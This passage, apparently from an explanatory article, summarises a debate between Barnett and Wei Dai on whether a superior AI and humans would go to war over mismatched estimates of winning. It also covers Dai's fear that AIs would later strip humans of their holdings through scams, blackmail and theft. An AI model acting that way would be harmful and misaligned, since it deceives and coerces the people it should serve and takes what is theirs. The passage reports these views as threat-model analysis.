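Wei Dai, a computer engineer who answered Barnett in the same discussion, thought a war could start if an AI was 99 per cent sure of winning while people put their own chance at 50 per cent. With the costs in the worked example, the AI would demand at least 89 and people would concede at most 60, so no deal would satisfy both. Barnett agreed that human irrationality might cause a war, and put the chance at perhaps more than 10 per cent, but he didn't think war was the most likely outcome. He said people are already irrational, yet most of them don't live in a war zone at any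 given time. Dai replied that people can use many past wars to judge their chances against other humans, but have no past wars against AI to learn from.

Dai was more worried about what would happen after a peace agreement. Without credible assurances, he expected AIs to take what people had left, either all at once or gradually through scams, blackmail and theft. By then people would consume much more than they produced, so the rest of society would have little reason to protect them. He compared them to landlords after communist takeovers, whose legal titles didn't help them once the people in power had more to gain by taking their land.
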